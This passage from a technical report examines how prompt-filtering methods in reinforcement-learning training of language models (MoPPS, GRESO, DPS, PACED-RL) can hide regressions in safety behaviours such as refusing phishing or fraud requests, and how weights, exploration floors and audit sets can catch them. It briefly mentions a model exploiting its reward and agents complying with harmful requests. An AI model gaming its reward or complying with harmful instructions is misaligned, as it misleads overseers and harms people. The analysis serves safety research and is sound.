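MoPPS starts each prompt's pass-rate estimate at Beta(1,1). After 16 correct responses out of 16, the estimate for the phishing prompt is Beta(17,1), with a mean of 17/18, or 0.94. MoPPS updates estimates only for prompts in its current batch, so while it skips the phishing prompt, the mean stays at 0.94, even if the true pass rate has fallen to 0.6.

MoPPS's random draws could still return the prompt to training, but this is very unlikely. A draw from Beta(17,1) has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of landing between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 1 in 5 for an untried prompt.

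A different rule could shrink the evidence at every step, whether or not the model had answered the prompt. With a decay factor of 0.9, the success count after t skipped steps would be

1 + 16 × 0.9^t

and the failure count would stay at 1. The table compares the two rules when the true pass rate is 0.6 throughout.

| Steps skipped | Mean, no decay while skipped | Mean, decay at every step | Chance of a draw between 0.4 and 0.6, with decay |
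|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 15% |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 21% |

After 20 steps the prompt has a realistic chance of returning to the batch. The estimate would fall to 0.75 just as fast if the model hadn't changed and the true pass rate were still 0.999, because decay only makes the filter less certain. Decay therefore brings back every mastered prompt at the same rate, including those that need no correction. If a pool contained 1,000 mastered prompts and each returned once every 20 steps, they would fill 50 places per step, about a fifth of a batch of 256.

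One new measurement may not be enough to keep a prompt in training. Suppose MoPPS selects the phishing prompt while the prompt's estimate is still Beta(17,1), and the model refuses in 10 of 16 responses. With a decay factor of 0.9, the new counts are 25.4 and 7, so the mean falls only to 0.78. The next draw has about a 1% chance of landing between 0.4 and 0.6. The old perfect score still outweighs the new evidence, although the six failures did give training something to correct.

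Qu and colleagues prove a bound on MoPPS's error, but it doesn't cover skipped prompts. If the true pass rate changes by at most δ per step, and the model has just generated a new group, then with high probability

new error < λ × (previous error + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

where λ is the decay factor and η allows for chance in the new group. Applied step after step, this bound settles above 0.5. A forecaster that always guessed 0.5 could do no worse than that, so the theorem gives little assurance over a long run even for prompts that MoPPS samples at every step.

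GRESO, the filter based on streaks, has no decay. A skipped prompt keeps its streak, so its chance of inclusion doesn't recover with time. With a base exploration probability of 0.5, a prompt with a streak of five unanimous groups has a 1 in 32 chance of being sampled at each turn and a 73% chance of being skipped at all of the next ten turns. But once GRESO samples the prompt, a single mixed group resets the streak to zero, so GRESO responds to new evidence faster than MoPPS does.

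DPS applies decay to prompts it hasn't sampled. With a decay factor of 0.9, the forecast chance of mixed rewards for a prompt with a long run of perfect groups starts at about 8%, then rises to 24% after ten skipped steps and 29% after twenty. Under DPS's formulas, however, the forecast can't rise above one in three unless the model gives a wrong answer to that prompt. Untried prompts start at one in three, so a mastered prompt returns only when too few prompts with higher forecasts remain.

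On Countdown, Mao and colleagues found that when DPS discounted old results faster, it spread training more evenly over the pool and sampled its least-used prompt more often. Accuracy fell if DPS never discounted old results or if it kept only the latest one. They also partly attribute the weaker performance of History Resampling to staleness. That method excludes solved prompts for the rest of an epoch, and they call its assumption that those prompts stay solved too rigid.

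### Borrowing evidence from other prompts

A filter could avoid some of this by using results from one prompt to update its forecast for another, as GPS does. In their GPS paper, Qu and colleagues argue that keeping a separate record for each prompt leaves rarely chosen prompts with stale estimates. It also makes the predictor slow to detect changes in the model, because it treats a prompt's difficulty as unchanged since the prompt was last chosen.

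The proof that sharing history never hurts applies only to an ideal predictor. GPS uses a small trained network, which has to infer from a prompt's text which other prompts resemble it. The network also learns only from prompts that its earlier predictions helped select.

The benefit of sharing for a rare category depends on whether the network can distinguish that category from the others. Suppose a pool has 950 plainly worded fraud requests, which the model refuses 99% of the time, and 50 role-play versions, for which the refusal rate has fallen to 60%. If the network can't distinguish the two kinds, it minimizes average squared error by predicting a refusal rate of 0.97 for every prompt. The table compares this prediction with old individual records that still give every prompt a rate of 0.94.

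| Forecast | Error on plain requests | Error on role-play requests | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old individual records (0.94) | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0079 |
| Shared estimate (0.97) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.0072 |

The shared estimate is better on average but worse for the role-play requests, which are the ones that need training. If the network could recognize role-play, the estimate could instead improve for these requests, because a few compliant responses would lower it for all 50, including those the filter had long skipped.

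Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, propose another shared predictor. Their method, PACED-RL, trains the model to match a target distribution in which correct responses are more likely. For each prompt, the target needs a normalizing constant, Z, also called the partition function, and a small network learns to predict it. They show that the pass rate is approximately

β × ln Z

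where β controls how strongly rewards shape the target. The exact formula also subtracts β times the KL divergence between the model before and after the update, but this term stayed below 0.004 in their tests, so they drop it. Computing the estimates for the whole training set takes about a tenth of a second or less per step, and PACED-RL then selects the prompts closest to 0.5.

One reason Kim and colleagues give for using this method is that a model can improve so much during one pass through a large dataset that a prompt's recorded accuracy is out of date by the next visit. They don't test this claim separately. The closest evidence is their comparison with MoPPS, in which PACED-RL averaged 32.1% against 30.4% on five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 40.1% against 38.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. But PACED-RL also replays earlier correct responses. Without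 the replay, the smaller model averaged 30.2%, slightly below MoPPS, so the comparison doesn't show that fresher estimates caused the gain.

After about 20 training steps, the correlation between PACED-RL's estimates and observed accuracy stayed above 0.5 on randomly chosen prompts. Random prompts are a better test than the training batch alone because they include some that the filter would skip.

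The network had more trouble with small changes in wording. Kim and colleagues gave it pairs of similar mathematics problems in which a small edit made one much harder. It rated the harder problem as harder in 65% of pairs at step 30 and in about 70% by the end of training, compared with 50% for guessing. Small changes in wording can matter for safety prompts too. A request to write a phishing email and a request to explain how to recognize one share many words, but the model may handle one well and the other badly.

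PACED-RL also provides a rare direct measure of how far a filter narrows the data. Over 150 steps, it trained the smaller model on 10,695 distinct prompts and the larger one on 11,962, or 55.7% and 62.3% of the number that uniform sampling reached. The chosen prompts became harder on average as the models improved, and late in training they came from the hardest part of the dataset. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that training did not collapse onto a small subset. But they don't report coverage by topic, so it's unclear whether some kinds of problem had nearly disappeared.

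Another version of the method chose prompts at random, favoring those with forecasts near 0.5. This lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 73.2% to between 71.4% and 72.2%. At the settings used, however, a prompt with a forecast of 0.5 was at most 1.9 times as likely to enter the batch as one with a forecast of 1. This is close to uniform sampling, so the result is little evidence of how much checking a few mastered prompts would lower accuracy.

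### Labels that were wrong from the start

A forecast can be wrong even if the model hasn't changed, because a small group of responses gives a poor estimate of the pass rate. A prompt that scores well by chance may then be dropped, and because dropped prompts get no new responses, its score can go uncorrected for the rest of the run.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how often repeated tests give a prompt the same difficulty label. They reexamined the claim in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that models barely improve on some hard prompts during training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on 1,023 MATH problems, using five random seeds, and labeled a prompt "hard" if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts.

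They compared two lists of hard prompts by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either. To predict it for a given number of responses, they estimated how pass rates were spread across the pool and calculated

average of q² / average of (2q − q²)

where q is the probability that a prompt gets the label in one test. The last column of the table converts the result into the number of prompts that two lists of 100 would share.

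| Responses per prompt | Predicted similarity | Shared prompts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 90 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93 |
| 242 | 0.90 | 95 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | 97 |

The last two rows are projections beyond the data used to fit the model. To test the method, predictions for 40 and 64 responses were fixed before the data were collected. The measured similarities were 0.85 and 0.87, slightly higher than the predicted 0.81 and 0.84 but within the stated margins. The numbers apply to this model, dataset and threshold, and a pool with fewer prompts near the threshold would need fewer responses.

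Most of the disagreement came from sampling rather than differences between training runs. With 32 responses per prompt, two tests of the same checkpoint had a similarity of 0.798, compared with 0.751 for models trained from different seeds. Resampling alone therefore produces a disagreement of 0.202, about 81% of the 0.249 between separately trained models.

These labels mark hard prompts, but the same formula applies to mastered ones. If the label requires all G responses to be correct, q is p^G. For a pool with pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, two tests with eight responses each would have a similarity of only 0.36. For a pool bunched near 0 and 1 (Beta(½,½)), it would be 0.55. Doubling the group to 16 barely changes either figure, because a perfect score is also harder with more responses. The prompts that a larger group labels as mastered do have higher pass rates on average.

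Pooling results from earlier visits reduces the effect of chance but makes the estimate more outdated than using only the latest group. At eight responses per visit, collecting 242 responses would take about 30 visits, and the model would change in the meantime. For a fixed checkpoint, Chakma and colleagues found that pooling works better. A single estimate from 128 responses gave a similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.79 when they split the responses into four blocks and required all four to label the prompt hard.

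The way a pipeline combines labels can matter even more. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 hard prompts and applied the earlier paper's rule, which excludes a prompt if it earned no reward in at least one of the five runs, leaving 74 prompts. Excluding only prompts that never earned a reward in the five runs left 228. Of the 218 prompts that the first rule excluded, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts, though some of these may have pass rates below 1%.

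Permanently removing solved prompts has the same weakness, because every visit gives a prompt another chance to look mastered by luck. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.8 has a 17% chance of eight correct responses out of eight on one visit, and an 84% chance of at least one such perfect group over ten visits. A rule that removes a prompt after its first perfect group would therefore eventually remove many prompts that the model still often fails, even if the model didn't change, and no later test would reveal the mistake.

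*Reinforce-Ada* likewise attributes the loss of signal from unanimous groups to taking too few samples, calling it a "statistical artifact". For a model partway through training, 35.3% of prompts had only correct answers when the model gave four responses per prompt, but only 10.2% did when it gave 256. So about seven in ten of the prompts that looked solved after four responses produced at least one wrong answer with more attempts.

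How much it matters to miss a rare failure depends on the prompt. One error in 256 attempts at an algebra problem is hardly worth the computation needed to find it, but it may be worth finding a phishing request that succeeds once in 256 attempts. More sampling can't eliminate the problem, because some failure rates will always be too low for a group of a given size to detect.

*Reinforce-Ada* mainly addresses hard prompts. It warns that a pipeline that first tests a prompt with a few responses and sees no successes will estimate its pass rate as zero and discard it, though such prompts most need attention. Its own method keeps discounted counts from earlier visits and adds a small prior, so the estimated pass rate, p, never reaches zero. The method then gives hard prompts more responses, roughly in proportion to 1/√p. Within set limits, a prompt with an estimated pass rate of 0.04 would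 get about five times as many responses as one near 1. Mastered prompts get the fewest, so the method would do little to find their rare failures. But every prompt in the batch gets a minimum number of responses, which a predictive filter doesn't guarantee.

Unreliable labels don't necessarily make training worse on average. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two rules for removing hard prompts, meaning those the model usually failed. After allowing for unanimous groups, one rule removed about 5% of the usable training signal and the other about 28%. The final models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on new problems. They caution that the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so it doesn't show that the rules are equally good. Removing prompts that the model usually gets right could have a different effect, especially on a category with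 few other prompts.

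## What importance weights and exploration floors can repair

Developers can keep a predictive filter and still counter some of this narrowing. An importance weight makes a rarely sampled prompt count for more when it is sampled. An exploration floor gives every prompt a minimum chance of being sampled, whatever the predictor forecasts. The two work best together, because weights only affect prompts that are sampled, and a floor limits how large the weights can grow.

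### Dividing by the inclusion probability

Suppose a pool contains N prompts. Let g(x) be the gradient that prompt x would contribute if the model answered it now, and w(x) its inclusion probability. If the model answered every prompt, the average gradient would be

(1/N) Σ g(x)

A filter lets prompt x in only some of the time, so its average contribution falls to w(x) × g(x). If the pipeline divides each selected prompt's gradient by w(x), the average contribution becomes

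w(x) × g(x)/w(x) + (1 − w(x)) × 0 = g(x)

Summing this over the pool recovers the full-pool average. The multiplier 1/w(x) is the importance weight. The derivation works only if every inclusion probability is greater than zero.

In the earlier pool of 9,000 mathematics prompts and 1,000 safety prompts, one pass through the filter kept 4,500 mathematics prompts and 150 safety prompts. Weighting these by 2 and 6.7 restores the original totals and raises the safety share from 3.2% back to 10%. This corrects only for the filter. GRPO still gives more weight to prompts with intermediate pass rates, so the safety prompts' share of its total weight rises from 0.4% to only 1.2%, the same as without a filter.

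The weights don't require an accurate forecast. Even if the predictor still rates the phishing prompt as mastered after the model has started to comply, the probability of including the prompt is known, and the correction is right on average.

Importance weighting is much older than language models. *Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) builds on importance sampling from 1970s econometrics and on importance-weighted active learning, which Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford introduced in 2009. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to have labeled. The weighted version chooses at random with unequal probabilities, then reweights the chosen examples. Prioritized experience replay, a 2015 technique for training game-playing agents, replays surprising experiences more often and multiplies each update by a power of the importance weight. The exponent rises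 toward 1 during training, so the correction is only partial at first.

### The price of a large weight

A prompt with an inclusion probability of 0.05 has a weight of 20, so on average it is included one time in twenty and its gradient is then multiplied by 20. The variance of its contribution is its squared gradient times (1 − w)/w, where w is the inclusion probability. This multiplier is 1 when w is 0.5, 19 when w is 0.05 and 999 when w is 0.001.

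This makes the correction for rare failures erratic. In the earlier example, a filter that skipped 95% of the safety prompts cut the failures in one pass from about 160 to about 8. Weights of 20 bring the average weighted count back to 160, but its standard deviation from one pass to the next is about 60, compared with 13 without the filter. If a category of harm has no failures among its sampled responses, weighting can't restore them.

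A correction that is right on average can also be missing from a particular run. Under GRESO's streak rule with a base probability of 0.5, a prompt has a weight of 32 after five unanimous groups in a row, but GRESO has a 73% chance of skipping it on all of its next ten turns, and the weight has no effect during those turns. If GRESO does sample the prompt, the model receives 32 turns' worth of correction in one update.

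A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

It equals the number of prompts when all weights are the same and falls toward 1 when one weight dominates. The table shows it for the same pool, with half of the mathematics prompts included throughout. The last two columns are per 256 sampled prompts, averaged over many passes.

| Inclusion probability of safety prompts | Weight | Safety prompts sampled | Effective sample size |
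|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25.6 | 256 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 223 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.8 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.6 | 48 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 6 |

The problem may not show up in a single batch. At an inclusion probability of 0.01, about 57% of batches contain no safety prompts. The weights in such a batch are all equal, so its effective sample size is the maximum of 256.

The measure can also be too pessimistic, because it ignores the gradients. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias*, study weights for human corrections to machine translations. These corrections come disproportionately from certain users and kinds of error. They give a counterexample in which each gradient is proportional to its inclusion probability, so every weighted gradient is the same and unequal sampling adds no variance.

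Sampling in proportion to gradient size is in fact the rule with the lowest variance. Mohri and colleagues extend it to items that differ in cost:

sampling probability ∝ gradient size / √cost

They apply the rule to responses, but it can be extended to prompts. The squared advantages in every mixed group have the same sum. If we therefore assume that all mixed groups produce gradients of equal size, a prompt's typical (root-mean-square) gradient is proportional to the square root of its chance of producing a mixed group. With groups of eight and equal compute per prompt, the rule would sample a prompt with a pass rate of 0.98 about 39% as often as one at 0.5, and a prompt at 0.999 about 9% as often. GRESO's sampling rate after five unanimous groups was 3%.

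Prompts that are answered with short refusals would be sampled even more often. If responses to the phishing prompt were one-ninth as long as solutions to an algebra problem, the adjustment for response length would triple the phishing prompt's sampling rate, to slightly above that of the algebra problem. This calculation is rough because response length may also affect gradient size, but it suggests that many filters sample mastered safety prompts too rarely even if efficiency is the only goal.

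### Capped, rescaled and averaged weights

Developers can cap the weights to limit the variance, but this restores less of the balance. The next table uses the same pool, with an inclusion probability of 0.05 for safety prompts and therefore an uncapped weight of 20.

| Largest weight allowed | Safety share of total weight | Effective sample size per 256 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10% | 148 |
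| 10 | 5.3% | 221 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 250 |
| No weighting | 1.1% | 256 |

Zhang and colleagues show that capping the importance weights introduces a bias equal to the average of the gradient times the part of the weight above the cap. The bias therefore falls on the prompts the filter skips most often.

Another option is self-normalization, which divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights in the batch. This keeps the size of the update steady but introduces a bias that shrinks as the batch grows. In a batch of one, the weight cancels out, so the selection bias remains. With batches of 256 and an inclusion probability of 0.01 for safety prompts, the average share of the normalized weight on those prompts would be about 8.6% instead of 10%. Dividing every weight by the same fixed constant avoids this bias because it only rescales the gradient. Mohri and colleagues use such a constant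 to center their weights around 1 for stability.

Calculating one weight per category can leave an imbalance inside the category. In the earlier example, where the inclusion probabilities were 2% for plainly worded safety requests and 28% for role-play scenarios, every safety prompt would get a weight of 6.7. The total for safety would be correct, but role-play would still count 14 times as much as plain requests. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with two equally common types of record, whose gradients are 0 and 2 and whose selection probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The average selection probability of 0.5 is accurate, but weighting by it gives an estimated gradient of 1.8 instead of the true average of 1.0.

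One advantage of category weights is that they preserve a deliberate curriculum within each subject. Full importance weights restore the uniform-sampling objective, which would cancel the emphasis on hard problems that *Prompts Live on an Arc* introduces. Developers could keep that emphasis in mathematics and use category weights only to restore the balance between mathematics and safety.

### What a weight cannot restore

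An importance weight multiplies the gradient a prompt provides, so if the model refuses the phishing request in all eight responses, the group adds no reward gradient at any weight. Importance weights can therefore restore the influence of rare failures, but they can't preserve a fully solved behavior. Preserving it requires a penalty on change, such as MCPO's hinge-KL, or renewed sampling that detects the first failures. In a pipeline with an ordinary KL penalty, the weight can multiply that term too, which would restore the prompt's share of the penalty.

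Weights also fail when the inclusion probability is zero or unknown, which rules out several existing designs:

| Method | Inclusion probability of a mastered prompt | Can weights correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| GRESO | p_e^z, where z is the streak | Yes, but the weight grows with every unanimous group |
| MoPPS | Depends on random draws for all the candidates | Only with an estimate, for example from repeating the draws |
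| DPS | 0 or 1, depending on the prompt's rank | No |
| DEPO | 0 if the forecast is above 0.8 | No |
| ReNCE | 0 after permanent removal | No |

Rules like the one Zhang and Stratos use in ReNCE leave an error that longer training can't remove. For problems simpler than language-model training, Mohri and colleagues bound the final error by

(a term that shrinks as 1/√T) + D × (1/N) × Σ G(x), summed over the omitted prompts

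where T is the number of updates, D is the width of the range of possible parameters, and G(x) is an upper limit on the prompt's gradient. The second term looks harmless if the omitted prompts have tiny gradients. But G(x) has to hold for every setting of the parameters, including those at which the model no longer solves the prompt, so a zero gradient today doesn't make it small.

Shu and colleagues prove a similar limit for supervised training on stored responses. If the stored responses account for a share s of the ideal model's probability, the best model confined to them falls short of the ideal objective by β ln(1/s), and extra epochs don't close the gap. When coverage is weak but not zero, they recommend drawing new responses from the updated model. Their theorem concerns missing responses, but missing prompts cause the same problem, and fresh sampling is again the remedy.

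### How exploration floors work

Suppose a pipeline draws batches of 256 from a pool of 10,000 prompts and sets an exploration floor by choosing 5% of each batch uniformly from the whole pool. The floor then supplies about 13 prompts per step. On average, it draws about 1.3 prompts per step from a category of 1,000, but only one every 16 steps from a category of 50. It draws any particular prompt once every 781 steps on average.

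If the small category of 50 prompts has a pass rate of 0.98, about 15% of its groups of eight will contain a failure, so a correction will occur about once in 105 steps, or about four times in a run of 450 steps. Developers can make corrections more frequent by setting a floor for each category. Reserving one place per step for each of 20 categories would use 7.8% of the batch and give the small category about 16 times as many visits.

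A floor can be a minimum probability, a reserved share of the batch, or a maximum time between visits. The table compares them for 1,000 mastered safety prompts that the filter would otherwise always skip.

| Floor | Sampling it requires | Chance that a given prompt is still unvisited | If the number of mastered prompts doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 5% per pass | 50 visits per pass | 60% after ten passes | Cost doubles |
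| Five places per step, filled at random | 5 visits per step | 37% after 200 steps | Average wait doubles |
| No more than 200 steps between visits | 5 visits per step | 0% after 200 steps | Cost doubles |

A minimum probability is the easiest to combine with importance weights. If it is 5% per pass, no weight can exceed 20. A reserved share uses a predictable amount of compute, but it may not guarantee visits to solved prompts. Beam's fixed share for safety tasks still excluded those the model handled reliably. Of the three, only a time limit by itself guarantees a visit to every prompt, though a reserved share can do the same by working through a shuffled list instead of drawing at random. GRESO, MoPPS and DPS set no such time limit.

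A floor also gives the predictor new evidence. If the model has begun to comply with the phishing request, one visit to that prompt can reveal the change. GRESO would respond after one visit, but MoPPS might need several, so the same floor would help MoPPS less.

### Tests of importance weights

Mohri and colleagues tested importance weights with GRPO, but they applied them to responses, after the model had answered every prompt in the batch. Their method, Cost-Aware GRPO, samples responses for the update with probability proportional to

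|A| / √c

where A is the response's advantage and c is the combined length of the prompt and response in tokens. It then weights each response by one over its sampling probability. The size of the advantage stands in for the size of the gradient, which would be expensive to compute, and the two were almost perfectly correlated in their measurements.

A response from a unanimous group has an advantage of zero, so this rule never selects it. Skipping it loses no reward gradient, but these runs kept a small KL penalty, and importance weights can't restore that penalty for responses that are never selected. A smoothed variant takes 99% of its probability from the rule and 1% from uniform sampling. Every response can then be selected, but one with zero advantage has a weight of 100.

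Mohri and colleagues trained three Qwen models on DAPO's mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the checkpoint with the best average. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the easiest of the four tests.

| Model | Sampling of responses | AIME | AMC | MATH500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | All used once | 61.3% | 64.1% | 73.2% | 86.2% | 71.2% |
| | Weighted | 65.6% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
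| | Weighted, smoothed | 65.3% | 68.1% | 72.3% | 86.0% | 72.9% |
| 4B | All used once | 56.4% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 94.5% | 77.4% |
| | Weighted | 56.7% | 74.5% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 77.9% |
| | Weighted, smoothed | 56.9% | 72.0% | 86.8% | 94.2% | 77.4% |
| 8B | All used once | 58.3% | 72.8% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 78.5% |
| | Weighted | 58.5% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 95.2% | 78.8% |
| | Weighted, smoothed | 58.5% | 74.0% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 78.5% |

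The main result is that the weighted 1.5B model matched ordinary GRPO's best AIME score with 28% fewer tokens in its updates, and the 8B model did so with 51% fewer. Ordinary GRPO improved very little late in the 8B run, so Mohri and colleagues also give a stricter comparison, in which the reduction was 17%. These reductions apply only to the updates, because the models still generated every response.

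The average never fell below that of ordinary GRPO in these runs, but GSM8K accuracy was lower in all six comparisons. The 8B model's error rate rose by a fifth, from 4.0% to 4.8%. That might be an early sign of lost reliability on easy problems, or chance. Raising the uniform share to 5% brought the 8B model's GSM8K score to 95.6%, still below the 96.0% of ordinary GRPO.

Another comparison suggests that chance differences between runs can be large. When Mohri and colleagues added a post-rollout filter to the 1.5B run, the weighted version averaged 69.8% and the smoothed version, which mixes in 1% uniform sampling, averaged 72.5%. The filter had already removed every response with zero advantage, so the smoothing should have changed most of the probabilities only slightly. Gains or losses of about 2.7 points are therefore hard to attribute to the weights.

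The method also tolerated some error in its estimates of gradient size. Adding random noise to the advantages did little harm at variances up to 0.1, but performance deteriorated as the variance approached 1. This is mildly encouraging for filtering with imperfect predictions, but none of these runs used weights to correct a filter that skips whole prompts or tracked whether solved prompts stayed solved.

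### Tests of returning to solved prompts

Most research in this area studies how little computation a model needs to reach a given score. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) surveys 80 methods and adopts the computing time needed to reach a target quality as the common measure. A method can do well on this measure even if the model gets worse at a behavior it had mastered, as long as the overall score holds up.

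In GRESO, Zheng and colleagues adjust the exploration setting to keep easy unanimous groups near a target of 8.3% of all generated groups. This controls how much computation is spent on solved prompts, but it doesn't guarantee each of those prompts a minimum number of visits.

As the model masters more of the pool, each solved prompt is therefore sampled less often. Suppose the model has mastered 4,000 of 10,000 prompts and GRESO samples all of the rest. To keep easy unanimous groups at 8.3% of the total, it would sample about 14% of the mastered prompts per pass. Once the model has mastered 8,000, the figure falls to 2.3%. If 1,000 of those were safety prompts with typical streaks, they would get about 23 visits per pass between them, and GRESO doesn't guarantee a minimum for any category. In Zheng and colleagues' run, the exploration probabilities for easy and hard prompts both fell after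 the first epoch, and only the probability for hard prompts later began to rise.

GRESO roughly matched dynamic sampling's accuracy with far fewer rollouts. The largest saving was for a 7B model, where it used 3.4 million rollouts instead of 11.4 million. Across six combinations of model and training data, its average accuracy ranged from 0.5 points below dynamic sampling's to 0.6 points above. On MATH500, where the models' scores were highest, GRESO scored 0.2 to 1.0 points lower in five of the six combinations and 1.1 points higher in the other. These differences are small and may be due to chance. The comparison is also between two complete methods, so it can't show how much GRESO's exploration contributed.

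*MiMo* (2025) describes a more direct floor, which Xiaomi used to train the reasoning model MiMo-7B. The training used dynamic sampling, which became less efficient as the model solved more problems. In preliminary studies, removing the solved problems entirely made the updates unstable. Xiaomi instead moved them to a separate pool and gave each draw a 10% chance of coming from it.

*MiMo* reports that this stabilized the updates and made sampling more efficient, especially late in training, but gives no comparative figures. Why the updates became more stable is also unclear. The training had no KL penalty, and dynamic sampling discards unanimous groups. If it also discarded unanimous groups from the easy pool, problems in that pool could affect the updates only when some of the model's answers to them were wrong. The benefit would then have come from correcting failures on supposedly solved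 problems, which is how renewed sampling should work.

This is evidence only about stability and efficiency, because Xiaomi does not report whether the model could still solve the problems it had already solved. ReMind's 2% review budget provides more direct evidence on retention, though only for visual reasoning. MiMo's pool also couldn't protect everything the model had mastered, because before reinforcement learning began, Xiaomi removed every mathematics problem that an earlier version of the model solved in more than 90% of 16 attempts.

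## Detecting lost coverage and category-level regression during a run

Weights and floors lower the risk of losing coverage or safety behaviors, but developers still need to check whether a loss has occurred. The curves they usually watch are unreliable for this because they are computed from the prompts that the filter selected.

### Why training curves can miss a loss

Suppose a filter keeps half of the 9,000 mathematics prompts and 15% of the 1,000 safety prompts in the earlier pool, and 200 of those 1,000 safety prompts are about fraud. During training, the model gets better at mathematics but stops refusing one in five of the fraud requests.

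| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solved | 50% | 55% |
| Fraud requests refused | 99% | 79% |
| Other safety prompts handled correctly | 99% | 99% |
| Average reward on selected prompts | 51.6% | 56.3% |
| Average reward on the full pool | 54.9% | 59.0% |

The loss on fraud lowers the average reward on selected prompts by only 0.13 percentage points, while the gain in mathematics raises it by 4.8. The average over the full pool also rises. A batch of 256 would contain one or two fraud prompts, too few for anyone to notice the decline from step to step.

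Some filters make the training reward even less informative. MoPPS selects prompts with estimated pass rates near 0.5, so if those estimates are accurate, the average reward stays near 0.5 whether the model is improving or getting worse.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about small-scale training runs, advises developers to log the share of zero-variance groups and to split it into all-right and all-wrong groups. Once the responses in each group stop differing in reward, Verma writes, "learning has stopped, even if the dashboard looks fine." A predictive filter weakens this check too. It skips prompts whose responses it expects to be all right or all wrong, so the share of all-right groups can stay low after the model has mastered most of the pool. The count also misses any failures that begin on skipped prompts.

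Verma recommends a dashboard that tracks the variety of the model's responses (entropy), the mean and spread of the reward, the KL divergence from the reference model, the gradient size, and the rate of formatting errors. In Verma's experience, these metrics often change 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. All are averages over the batch, with no breakdown by category.

In one of Verma's runs, the reward held at about 0.50 while accuracy on a search task fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Accuracy fell because the model exploited its reward, not because of a filter, but only a separate test revealed the drop.

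### Keeping an exposure log

An exposure log records which prompts the filter considered at each step, which it selected, and each prompt's category and forecast. It takes almost no computation, and developers can use it to see which parts of the pool are disappearing from training.

The most basic summary is each category's inclusion rate, the number of its prompts that entered training divided by the number the filter considered. A fall from 50% to 1% is an obvious warning. But the rate can miss a loss of variety within a category, such as a shift from plainly worded requests to role-play. It also counts prompts that entered training but taught the model nothing, so the log should include the number of mixed groups in each category.

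The time since the model last answered each prompt shows how old the filter's evidence is. The longest waits matter more than the average, which can hide a few neglected prompts. If the model last answered 95 prompts in a category 10 steps ago and the other five 400 steps ago, the average wait is only about 30 steps. For prompts the model has never answered, the log should count the wait from the start of the run. A short wait does not indicate whether the model's answers were right.

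Developers can also count the distinct prompts the model has trained on, as Kim and colleagues did for PACED-RL. But a running total can never fall. If a model trains on all 10,000 prompts in its first pass and on the same 500 from then on, the total will still be 10,000 at the end. Counting only prompts from the last 100 steps or so avoids this problem, but near-identical prompts still count as distinct.

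Embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, help with near-duplicates because similar texts get similar numbers. The simplest comparison is the distance between the average embedding of the selected prompts and that of the full pool. If a filter drops one category entirely and samples everything else evenly, this distance equals

s × (distance between the category's average and the average of all other prompts)

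where s is the category's share of the pool. For a category of 50 prompts in a pool of 10,000, s is 0.005, so losing the whole category moves the average by only half a percent of that gap. Chance differences between batches could easily be larger. Developers should therefore compare the distance with that of random samples of the same size, and also calculate it within each category.

Two sets of prompts can have the same average embedding even if one lacks all the unusual prompts. Measures such as maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions, can detect the difference. But no distance between texts shows how the model should respond to them, and a harmful request can have almost the same embedding as a harmless one.

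An exposure log describes the training data, so it can't show whether the model has got worse. Performance may be stable in a rarely sampled category and can still decline in a well-sampled one. For example, Beam's compliance with harmless requests fell even though safety tasks kept a fixed 5% share of its training.

### Designing an audit set

Developers can test for changes in behavior with an audit set, which is a fixed collection of prompts grouped by category that they never filter or train on. Each category of harm needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests. The fraud category, for example, could pair requests for phishing emails with requests for staff training on how to spot them.

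Each category in the set should also include some requests that involve tools and some in which the harmful instruction comes from the system prompt. A test limited to ordinary chat would miss the failures of the search agents, which still refused harmful requests in chat, and of the early Claude Opus 4, which complied with harmful system prompts.

Developers run the audit on the starting model and then at checkpoints fixed in advance, such as every 50 steps. If they test only when a curve looks odd, they will miss losses that don't change the curves. They should choose audit prompts without regard to the starting model's score. If they want to follow mastered prompts in particular, they need fresh responses from the starting model as a baseline, to allow for the resampling effect.

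The test conditions have to stay the same as well. One of Verma's trained models, with 14 billion parameters, beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable next token, but with reasoning switched on, it scored 23.6 points lower than the starting model. Verma therefore insists on running both models with the same script. In a safety audit, the script should also count unfinished responses separately so that they aren't counted as refusals.

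### How many prompts each category needs

A good model rarely fails, so a serious loss can be a small change in percentage terms. A fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 97% triples the number of harmful requests that the model answers. If each model gives one response per prompt, the number of prompts needed to detect a fall is about

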